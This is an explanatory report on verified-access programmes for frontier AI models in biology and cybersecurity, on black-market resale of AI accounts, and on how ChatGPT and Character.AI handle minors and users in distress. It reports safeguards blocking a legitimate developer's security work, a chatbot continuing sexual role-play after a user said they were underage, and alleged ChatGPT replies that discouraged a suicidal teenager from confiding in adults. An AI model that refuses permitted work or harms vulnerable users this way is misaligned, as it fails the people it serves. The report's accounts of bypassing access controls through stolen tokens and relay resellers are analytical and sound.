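OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program serves selected institutions that already have a service agreement. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons. OpenAI calls its approach conservative and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can considerably hinder beneficial research.

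Another programme gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's general models for biology. Applicants must prove who they are and whom they represent, and show that the research fits their institution's purpose. To manage the risk from an organisation's own staff, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also requires a way to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

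The organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. This gives the organisation a financial reason to supervise its staff to prevent ordinary misuse. The requirement is much less useful against a deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen, since hardly any institution could pay for the damage.

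OpenAI also has specialised models for biology. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes the first, GPT-Rosalind, as a tool for the early stages of research, such as forming hypotheses and planning experiments. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for approved customers including Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In June, OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also offers access, subject to review, to government and public-health teams that prepare for outbreaks.

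A laboratory that wants GPT-Rosalind needs someone with authority to apply for it. That person verifies the organisation, describes the research and its intended use, and completes a government ID check. OpenAI's *Request access* lists three criteria: research with a clear public benefit, good safety oversight and strict control over who can use the model. After approval, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access. Each user or group in the workspace still needs permission. A university email address isn't enough, because approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to the rest of the university.

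OpenAI's *GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier provides an older model for everyday work, such as reviewing papers and analysing data. The Research tier covers frontier biology and includes GPT‑6 Rosalind Research for a limited group of organisations. US university laboratories have their own application route.

OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, even though Research users get the more powerful model. This makes sense if Research applicants are vetted more thoroughly, because a developer has more reason to monitor users it knows less about. But approving the wrong person for Research would still be the most damaging mistake, and lighter monitoring there makes safety depend heavily on the initial review.

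Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the first participants had enrolled. By late November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited life-science researchers to apply for access to the newest model.

The benefit to approved scientists could be large. In one test, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organisations made and tested the designs. Nearly half worked, across 12 targets, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical for protein design. Scientists who can't use the model may lose months of laboratory work.

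### Why is entry narrower in biology?

The main reason is the size of the possible harm. In the earlier example with the greatest harm, a tier was better than a block only if it kept out all but about one malicious user in 1,700. An ID check and a description of someone's work are far too weak to meet that standard. A developer can try to get closer by accepting only institutions that have laboratory oversight, people responsible for safety and a record of legitimate research.

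Defence is also slower in biology. When defenders find a software flaw, its maintainers can sometimes send a fix to millions of computers within days. There is no comparably fast way to protect a population from a new pathogen, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. A verified security researcher who reports a flaw can quickly protect the public from other attackers. A biologist's work may be just as valuable, but it is less likely to stop an attack already under way.

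Requiring users to apply through an institution is also less of a burden in biology than it would be in cybersecurity. Many skilled security researchers work alone, need only a computer and earn money by reporting flaws. Most professional biologists already belong to an organisation that can apply for them, because research on living organisms usually needs a laboratory. The exceptions include independent computational biologists and scientists at institutions that a developer can't easily verify.

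Institutional checks can't remove the risk that a trusted employee will cause harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence scientist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Someone in his position could probably have passed a check of identity, employer and research purpose. OpenAI's rules on insider threats therefore matter at least as much as its ID check, although the institution has to enforce most of them.

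The entry rules for a verified-access tier can be too strict. If a biology model gives attackers little that they couldn't get from textbooks or other models, keeping scientists out prevents little harm and delays useful research. Developers should therefore revise the rules as they learn how much the model helps attackers. They have good reason to start with strict rules, because they can admit more laboratories later but can't undo an outbreak that resulted from an approval.

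### What can an unverified user do in December 2026?

Paying customers can use the companies' most capable general models without joining any of these programmes. The restrictions apply to particular kinds of work.

| Model | Access without verification |
|---|---|
| GPT‑6.2 Astra | Available with standard cybersecurity safeguards |
| GPT‑5.6 Cyber and GPT‑6 Cyber | None |
| GPT-Rosalind models | None |
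| Claude Fable 5.2 | Available, but flagged biology and hacking requests go to weaker models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Available, but Anthropic may block work such as malware analysis |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | No direct access |

OpenAI's standard access to GPT‑6.2 Astra is meant for helping users secure programs through work such as reviewing code, planning for likely threats and installing patches. A user's organisation has to join Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals on tasks such as authorised penetration tests.

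Anthropic's public models can also review code and, under the rules it set out in September and October, look for flaws in a user's own source code. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic still sent Opus models the requests to write attack code, test someone's defences or do professional life-science research.

For much other scientific work, the default restrictions make little difference. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of long computer-based research tasks, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%. A physicist might never notice the restrictions, but a biologist designing proteins would run into them at once and would need to go through an institution or a verification programme to use Mythos 5.2.

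## Who gets past verification, and who is wrongly shut out?

Like a safety classifier, a verification check can produce false negatives, which let malicious users into the tier, and false positives, which keep legitimate users out. A stricter check usually lets in fewer malicious users but keeps out more legitimate ones. If Anthropic stopped asking security firms for proof of past work, more honest newcomers and more impostors would get in.

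Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how often it wrongly admits or refuses applicants, or even how many applications it refuses. In April 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding its cybersecurity programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but that figure excludes everyone it turned away. Anthropic publishes appeal figures, but they cover banned accounts, not refused applications. The evidence on both errors is therefore indirect, and comes from the entry rules, reports on the black market and testimony from a few users.

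### Why identity doesn't prove intent

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person with a real job, but not what they will do with their access. In December 2025, two men who had worked in cybersecurity pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks on US companies in 2023. One had managed responses to cyberattacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. The attacks had no known connection with restricted AI models, but people with such careers could probably pass an identity check and describe plausible security work.

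No developer appears to have reported an attack by someone who passed the checks for a verified-access programme. This is only mildly reassuring, because the programmes are new and an illegal break-in can look much like an authorised test in the logs. The developer may find out that a break-in was illegal only if the victim complains.

Criminals can also use an account that belongs to someone else. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, describes a study of the black market for AI access by Okta, a company that sells login security. Okta examined data criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, and found several dozen API keys and thousands of login tokens that still worked. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who has one can take over the session without passing any login check. Many of the tokens were for Google, Microsoft or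 Amazon accounts in general, so the study doesn't show how many gave access to AI.

A weakness in the account-security rules for the tiers is that a physical security key stops a thief from logging in but doesn't by itself protect a session that is already open.

Account theft can also do more damage than deception. In the earlier hypothetical example, a tier worth 3,500 units admitted 6,000 legitimate users and kept out nearly all the malicious ones, each of whom would have done 5,000 units of harm. If a thief took over just one of the 6,000 accounts and did 5,000 units of harm, the tier would be worth −1,500, and blocking everyone would have been better. A developer that notices the theft within hours can prevent most of that harm, so detecting stolen accounts may matter as much as checking applicants.

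### The trade in resold access

Some sellers trade in other people's accounts. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told the Financial Times that underground markets sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. 龙, who relays the interview in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, writes that some sellers promise to replace an account for free if the developer bans it. Okta saw discounts of 70% to 90%. It also found a service called Poison Claude that reportedly used promotional cloud credits to sell cheap access to Anthropic's models and had almost 900 active users.

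Much of the demand comes from China, where US developers do not offer their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells access there. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who says that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Resellers can pass requests through relay servers, which hide where the user is. The number of these servers is unclear. The headline of *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000, but the summary gives "over 10,800".

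Many of the buyers are probably ordinary programmers who can't open their own accounts. Shutting them out creates a market that malicious users can also buy from. The market also makes malicious users harder to find, because their requests reach the developer mixed with everyone else's.

However, this trade seems to be mainly in ordinary accounts, which still have the default safeguards. It is good evidence that people can get around bans and country restrictions, but weak evidence about verified tiers. A verified account should be harder to replace, because the seller needs another approved person, not just another email address. It would also be worth more to a criminal, which gives sellers a reason to try to obtain one.

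Developers face a similar problem when people use their model through another company's product, because that company's account may carry requests from thousands of users the developer has never checked.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describes criminals using software that security teams had built to test their own defences, which lets AI agents search for weaknesses quickly and continuously. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

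Someone who can use either of those doesn't need to deceive a verification programme. The NCSC also said the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So neither keeping the most capable models from these attackers nor giving them to the victims, who mostly needed to fix known problems, would have made much difference.

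### Do open-weight models make the tiers pointless?

An attacker refused by every developer can still download an open-weight model. Lawfare argued in mid-2026 that such models had become "extremely useful" for organising attacks, although the one it discussed was worse than the best closed models at finding and exploiting flaws.

The difference was still large that July. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

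Moonshot's next model did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June. Judging by these tests, anyone could then download a model with similar hacking ability.

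Open-weight models can also be cheaper. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far into the network. Safeguards did little to slow the testers.

The usual reply is that even a short delay lets defenders find and fix flaws first. When OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February, it expected capable open-weight models to arrive and gave this as a reason to strengthen defenders from the start.

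The delay helps more when defenders work faster. If they fix 10% of the remaining dangerous flaws each month, they will have fixed about 41% after five months, and attackers with an open-weight model can use the other 59%. If they fix 25% a month, only about 24% will remain, so the same restriction protects far more people.

Recent events suggest that fixing flaws is slow. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a month in which researchers disclosed so many serious flaws that the people responding to them were under strain. Lambert, who has long worked on open models, sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. The Firefox experiment in Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* shows that published fixes can also help attackers.

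So open-weight models limit how long each restriction is useful, but they don't make the tiers pointless. A tier is most valuable in the months after a large jump in ability, and only if the defenders who have access can get fixes to everyone else. AISI's results cover only cybersecurity, so they do not show whether a restriction on biology would stay useful for longer.

Substitution also makes a wrongful refusal less harmful, because a legitimate researcher can download the same model as the attacker. That helps little if the researcher lacks the hardware to run it or has clients who won't allow a Chinese model to be used on their code.

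### Which legitimate users are left out?

The rules exclude many legitimate users before anyone looks at their applications, let alone wrongly rejects them. The table covers the cybersecurity programmes.

| Group | What stands in the way | Could a better application help? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers without a public record | The reviewer has little to check | Yes, once they have published some work |
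| Individuals who test defences by attacking them | OpenAI and Anthropic offer individuals only the lowest tier | No, they need an organisation |
| Free users | Both companies require a paid plan | No, they have to pay |
| Applicants in some countries | The programme is unavailable or the developer sees a risk there | Usually not |
| Customers of other companies' platforms | The platform may not support verification | No, the platform has to act |

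Only the first obstacle depends mainly on how much the developer knows about the applicant. The others depend on the applicant's money, employer, location or software. Some of these are reasonable substitutes for trust, since an organisation can supervise its staff but no one supervises an individual applicant. But a student who looks for flaws in free software may be just as honest as a bank's security team and have far less money.

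A lack of public record is also hardest on people at the start of a career. They may need public credit for finding a flaw before they can use the better model that might help them find their first one. Malicious users without skills face the same problem, but an experienced criminal can build a reputation by finding and reporting a real flaw.

The problem with platforms affected a customer of Cursor, a popular coding tool, in June 2026. The customer was developing cybersecurity software, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked most of their requests. They wrote in *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that they had applied to Anthropic for verification and Anthropic had told them to ask Cursor. Cursor had no application process, but a staff member replied that the company was working on one and would offer it to enterprise teams first. This is one person's account, but it shows how someone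 can be shut out without either company deciding that they are untrustworthy.

By October, Anthropic had a process for such customers. The platform gives them a link to apply to Anthropic directly. This process works only on platforms that support the programme, and the highest tier isn't available through it.

An applicant with a spotless record can still be refused because of their location. Anthropic considers the risk that a government will force a user to give it access. That risk is serious, and a researcher in a country with a coercive government can't remove it by being honest. But people in such countries also run hospitals and power grids that need protection.

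*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warns that restrictions favouring the US will push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If that happens, US developers will no longer see how people in those countries use AI. A refusal that prevents a small risk today could therefore make later misuse harder to detect.

If the companies published approval rates, the figures would leave out everyone who never applied. It would be more useful if they published refusals by reason, country and size of organisation, and how often a second review reversed the decision. A high reversal rate among small firms, for example, would be good evidence that the first review was wrongly excluding them.

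### What does verification cost in privacy?

Applicants pay for access partly with personal information, and somebody has to keep the images of their IDs and faces safe or delete them.

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach involving an outside customer-service provider. It said the attacker might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Those users had submitted the photos in appeals about their age, so some were trying to correct a mistake. A developer can promise to delete documents after a routine check and still collect thousands of them through appeals.

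Stored requests can be more sensitive than a passport. A security professional may paste in a client's source code and ask the model to confirm an unfixed flaw. Anthropic keeps such requests on file by default. Members who use Claude through Google Cloud's agent platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region they use. A thief who got into these records could learn how to attack the organisations the programme is supposed to protect.

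Some legitimate users will decide not to apply, so the developer will never count them among rejected applicants. A consultant's contract may forbid sharing client data, and a researcher who investigates government spyware may not want their name and work stored together.

#### Proving one fact at a time

A developer often needs to know only one fact about a person, such as that they are an adult or hold a testing certificate. A digital credential can prove that fact without revealing the rest of the document:

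1. An organisation that people already trust, such as a professional body, checks the person's documents once.
2. It puts a digitally signed credential on the person's phone.
3. When the developer asks for proof, the phone confirms the one fact and withholds the person's name, address and date of birth.
4. The developer checks the signature and stores only the result.

*Selective disclosure* lets people prove one fact about themselves, such as their age, without revealing their other personal details. Some designs use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet that supports selective disclosure.

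A completely anonymous credential would make bans hard to enforce, because a banned user could pass verification again. A credential can instead give each developer a different permanent code for the same person. OpenAI could then recognise someone it had banned, but OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't compare their codes to track that person across both services.

These credentials don't show what someone intends to do, and people can lend or lose them. They work best for simple facts such as age or a qualification. They would be a poor fit for the highest cybersecurity tiers, where the developer has good reason to know exactly who is attacking a power grid and who authorised the attack. They also don't help self-taught researchers, who have no certificate.

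#### Letting customers keep the logs

Anthropic is preparing customer-held storage called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. With it, a breach at Anthropic would expose less, because the company would not hold every customer's requests in one place.

This arrangement should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, since the customer wants to find the culprit as much as Anthropic does. It is much weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer might delete or change the evidence. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping a digital fingerprint of each log, which would reveal later changes but not the log's contents. The developer would also need the right to inspect the logs after a warning. Individuals are unlikely to benefit, because few run their own cloud storage.

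### Who should decide who may defend themselves?

Even if verification made few mistakes, private companies would still decide who gets the best tools for protecting a network. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria", and what people who are excluded can do about it. It adds that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have.

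Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI is shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI says it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to rely less on its own judgement, use clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and automate the decisions over time.

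A fixed rule is a good answer to the worry about favouritism because it treats a freelancer and a well-connected company alike. An automated check can also handle far more applicants than a committee, and it probably lets in many defenders whom a small invitation-only programme would never have considered.

But the decision is still central, even if it looks less so, because OpenAI chooses the criteria and not all of them are objective. One criterion in its June 2026 overview of the programme is the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Someone has to judge whether a small charity's security team does that more or less than a large software company's.

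Automation can also repeat a mistake on a large scale. If a system can't read one country's identity cards, it will refuse everyone who has no other ID. OpenAI's support staff can't override or explain a failed check, so an applicant may never find out what went wrong. A human reviewer may be biased but can listen to an applicant's explanation.

Objective criteria are therefore only part of the answer to RUSI's question. Refused applicants also need to be told why, and to be able to appeal to someone who can change the decision. An outside auditor could check whether the criteria work as the company intends by examining a sample of refusals, without publishing anyone's details.

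Letting a government decide who gets access wouldn't necessarily be fairer. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using its two newest models. An automated identity check could apply that rule perfectly and still shut out nearly every legitimate defender outside the United States.

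## How do consumer products treat minors and people in distress?

Minors and people in distress rarely ask for a stricter product, so developers have to infer who they are or protect everyone.

Age is easier to handle than distress because a developer can record it on an account and check it against a document. Distress can begin partway through a conversation and can't be verified that way. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT accounts by age but tries to detect distress in every user's conversations.

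### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August, it has placed users it believes to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter settings (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

Suppose a 24-year-old tutor uses ChatGPT every afternoon to prepare lessons on school algebra. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the following could happen:

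1. The tutor gives a true date of birth at sign-up and gets the adult version. Someone who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into teen mode.
2. A prediction model estimates the tutor's age anyway. It uses signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day when the account is active and how long the account has existed.
3. The school topics make the tutor look like a pupil, so OpenAI switches on teen mode. It sends an email and shows a notice in ChatGPT, but the account stays open.
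4. The tutor can carry on in teen mode or prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.
5. If Persona confirms that the tutor is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting the account's age.

When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it says it uses the safer settings.

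ChatGPT's teen mode reduces content such as gore, dangerous viral challenges and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play. Users see no ads, get reminders to take breaks, and may get step-by-step help with homework instead of answers. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can block access at certain hours and receive alerts about serious dangers, but they can't read the conversations.

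Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate, so a breach at OpenAI would not expose the selfie or ID. But not everyone can appeal. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. According to its current help page, availability varies by account. Adults moved into teen mode by a new prediction can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether they are eligible.

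### How often is the estimate wrong?

OpenAI does not appear to have published an error rate for its age-prediction system. The best-known figure is from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The Next Web (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for all users, not just minors.

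Neither report gives a separate rate for adults wrongly treated as minors. That rate matters a great deal because ChatGPT has far more adult users than teenage ones. Suppose ChatGPT has 1 billion weekly users, 100 million of them teenagers, and the system correctly identifies 88% of the teenagers.

| Share of adults wrongly put in teen mode | Number of adults | Adults as a share of everyone in teen mode |
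|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

In each row, the system also leaves 12 million teenagers in the adult version. OpenAI could identify more of them by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults as teenagers.

The threshold for blocking a request also applies to choosing a default mode. Suppose a user OpenAI knows nothing about has a 10% chance of being a minor. OpenAI should then start every unknown user in teen mode if leaving a teenager in the adult version does more than nine times as much damage as putting an adult in teen mode. An easy appeal strengthens the case for this default because a wrongly classified adult can leave teen mode in a few minutes by sending a selfie, though an adult who won't share their face or ID stays there permanently.

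In practice, OpenAI seems to be much less cautious than that. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested whether ChatGPT would notice teenagers who had registered as adults. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes how testers sent about 1,000 messages in a week about subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

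The system may still identify some real teenagers, since test accounts may lack the months of ordinary use that would reveal a user's age. But the test result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to use the safer settings when in doubt, because a user who keeps saying they are 13 should create some doubt.

OpenAI could probably fix this failure easily. Hardly anyone gains by falsely telling a chatbot they are 13, so the company could believe users who say so. Some adults will write such a sentence for a fictional character, and they could appeal being treated as minors.

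### Why OpenAI shelved its adult mode

The harm from mistaking a teenager for an adult depends on what the adult version contains. In October 2025, Altman proposed letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica, saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in early 2026, with explicit content limited to text.

OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult-content mode several times. On 26 March, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and OpenAI does not appear to have launched it by December.

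OpenAI had several reasons to delay "Adult Mode". It said in early March that it had higher priorities. Employees and investors worried about the social effects of sexual AI content, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company's eight outside advisers on well-being unanimously warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would almost certainly find ways to use it. With 100 million teenage users a week, the reported 12% error rate could have given millions of them access.

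OpenAI could have offered erotica only to adults who show ID, much as it offers hacking tools to verified professionals. Unlike most at-risk users, adults who want erotica have a reason to apply for access. An ID check would keep out most teenagers, but it would not protect a lonely 40-year-old from becoming dependent on the chatbot. The advisers' warning about dependence is therefore a better argument for the delay than the error rate is, and OpenAI was right to look for evidence about dependence first.

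### Character.AI's rule for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, a platform where people chat with AI characters created by other users, announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and lowered that limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters after the ban.

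The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The article puts the number affected at about 2 million people, or 10% of the company's 20 million users. Several families had also sued the company in the previous year.

This reason for the ban is quite different from OpenAI's reason for restricting content. A developer can try to filter out harmful answers, but a filter won't help if the danger is that a teenager spends hours a day with an artificial friend, because every answer can be harmless. Ending the chats addresses both dangers, provided the company knows which users are minors.

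Character.AI's blanket ban on chatbot access for minors still depends on telling ages apart. The company initially estimated age from the kind of character someone chose to talk to, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. It also announced a new system for checking ages. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but that the planned age checks immediately raised doubts.

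A stricter rule also makes each error more serious. An adult mistaken for a minor loses access to some content at OpenAI but to the main product at Character.AI. Teenagers also have more to gain by lying to Character.AI about their age, because those who tell the truth can't chat at all.

There appear to be no published figures on how much teenagers' use of Character.AI fell after the ban, or on whether they came to less harm. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, reports that weak enforcement makes it easy to sign up with a false age. It also cites evidence, which it describes as anecdotal, that teenagers still get in. Some teenagers may have moved to other chatbots, so even a large fall in their use of Character.AI wouldn't show that they were safer.

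*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, describes people who used them for comfort and to get through hard moments, and who experienced age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope. Some supported limits on sexual content but wanted alternatives and time to adjust. In one account, a user told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, and it carried on with sexual language.

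These accounts can't show how common either experience is, but they suggest that a company should plan ahead before it cuts people off. Character.AI gave its users less than four weeks' notice. A longer transition, with help finding other support, would probably have been kinder to those who depended most on the chats, but it would also have prolonged the risk the company wanted to end.

### What allegedly failed in the Raine case

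Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleged that ChatGPT had urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through. According to 404 Media, it also alleged that the chatbot drew him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place", whereas a trusted person might have encouraged him to get professional help.

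The complaint also alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened and the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and encourage despair in the next. If the allegation about flagged messages is correct, better detection alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI already had a warning and needed to respond to it better.

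Sorting users by age would not have been enough either, because adults can be at risk too. 404 Media also mentions a 56-year-old man who killed someone and then himself after ChatGPT reportedly indulged his paranoia.

### From detecting distress to alerting someone

OpenAI trains its models to recognise indirect signs of crisis as well as direct statements, since people in crisis don't always say so plainly. This approach will also flag some people who are not in crisis.

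The mildest response to a user who seems distressed is a careful answer that takes the person seriously, does not confirm a delusion and suggests talking to someone. ChatGPT can also give the number of a crisis line. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model. This is like the fallback for biology questions, except that OpenAI chooses the second model for how well it handles distress.

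A stronger response is to tell another person. OpenAI can alert a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's. For adults, a developer could let users name a *trusted contact*, a friend or relative whom the company may alert in a crisis. Users have to set this up while they are well, so the feature won't cover people who never expected to need it.

Each response needs its own threshold for how likely a crisis must be. Suppose offering a crisis line does 1,000 times as much good for someone in crisis as it does harm to someone who is merely sad. The developer should then offer it whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 0.1%. Suppose also that a correct alert to a parent does the same good as the crisis line, but a false alert does 100 times as much harm as an unneeded offer of the crisis line. The threshold for an alert is then about 9%. A false alert may reveal a private conversation,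 and some teenagers are in distress because of the parent who would receive the alert.

Tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute suggest that OpenAI sets a very high threshold for alerting parents. In the Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, sometimes for an hour, and no parent received an alert. The four alerts that did arrive were all for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

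After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts. Fowler says they also failed long after that period. Waiting for a pattern reduces false alarms, but a teenager in crisis may say so only once. A single explicit statement about planning suicide should therefore be able to trigger an alert.

The Institute also compared ChatGPT's answers before and after the launch of teen mode, using the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Clinical reviewers had marked the messages that warranted a crisis resource.

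| Response | Before teen mode | After teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |

ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual role-play. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model around the same time, so teen mode may not have caused the decline. But the tests give parents little reason to think that teen mode made ChatGPT better in a crisis. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one, and that parents would have no way of knowing this (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

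The Institute receives some of its money from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence. It rated OpenAI's ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

### How much did GPT-5 improve?

OpenAI's own results are much more favourable, although they come from an earlier model and cover users of all ages. On 3 October 2025, the company updated GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI then measured the change in three ways.

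| Subject | Estimated fall in inadequate answers in real use | Fall in undesired answers, as judged by clinicians | Automated score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

For the automated scores, another AI model checked answers to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The two scores compare GPT-5 before and after the update. The clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4o, so their figures measure a different improvement.

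The jump from 27% to 92% was on tests that OpenAI made deliberately hard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around situations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. The 27% score therefore does not mean that ChatGPT used to fail nearly three-quarters of people with symptoms of psychosis.

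Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models are equally good but fail on different questions. If a tester collects only questions that the first model got wrong, the second will look much better. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the gain comes from this effect. The clinicians' smaller figures are probably the better guide, since they don't depend on an AI model applying OpenAI's definitions.

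Even the clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in only 71% to 77% of cases, while two people guessing at random between two options would agree about half the time. Because experts disagree on what a perfect answer would be, no developer can write one for every distressed user.

The update also addressed long conversations, which matter because of the Raine case. OpenAI estimated that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. None of these tests followed real users to find out whether they got help or felt better, so the results show how good the answers were but not whether they prevented harm.

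### Do users need sorting at all?

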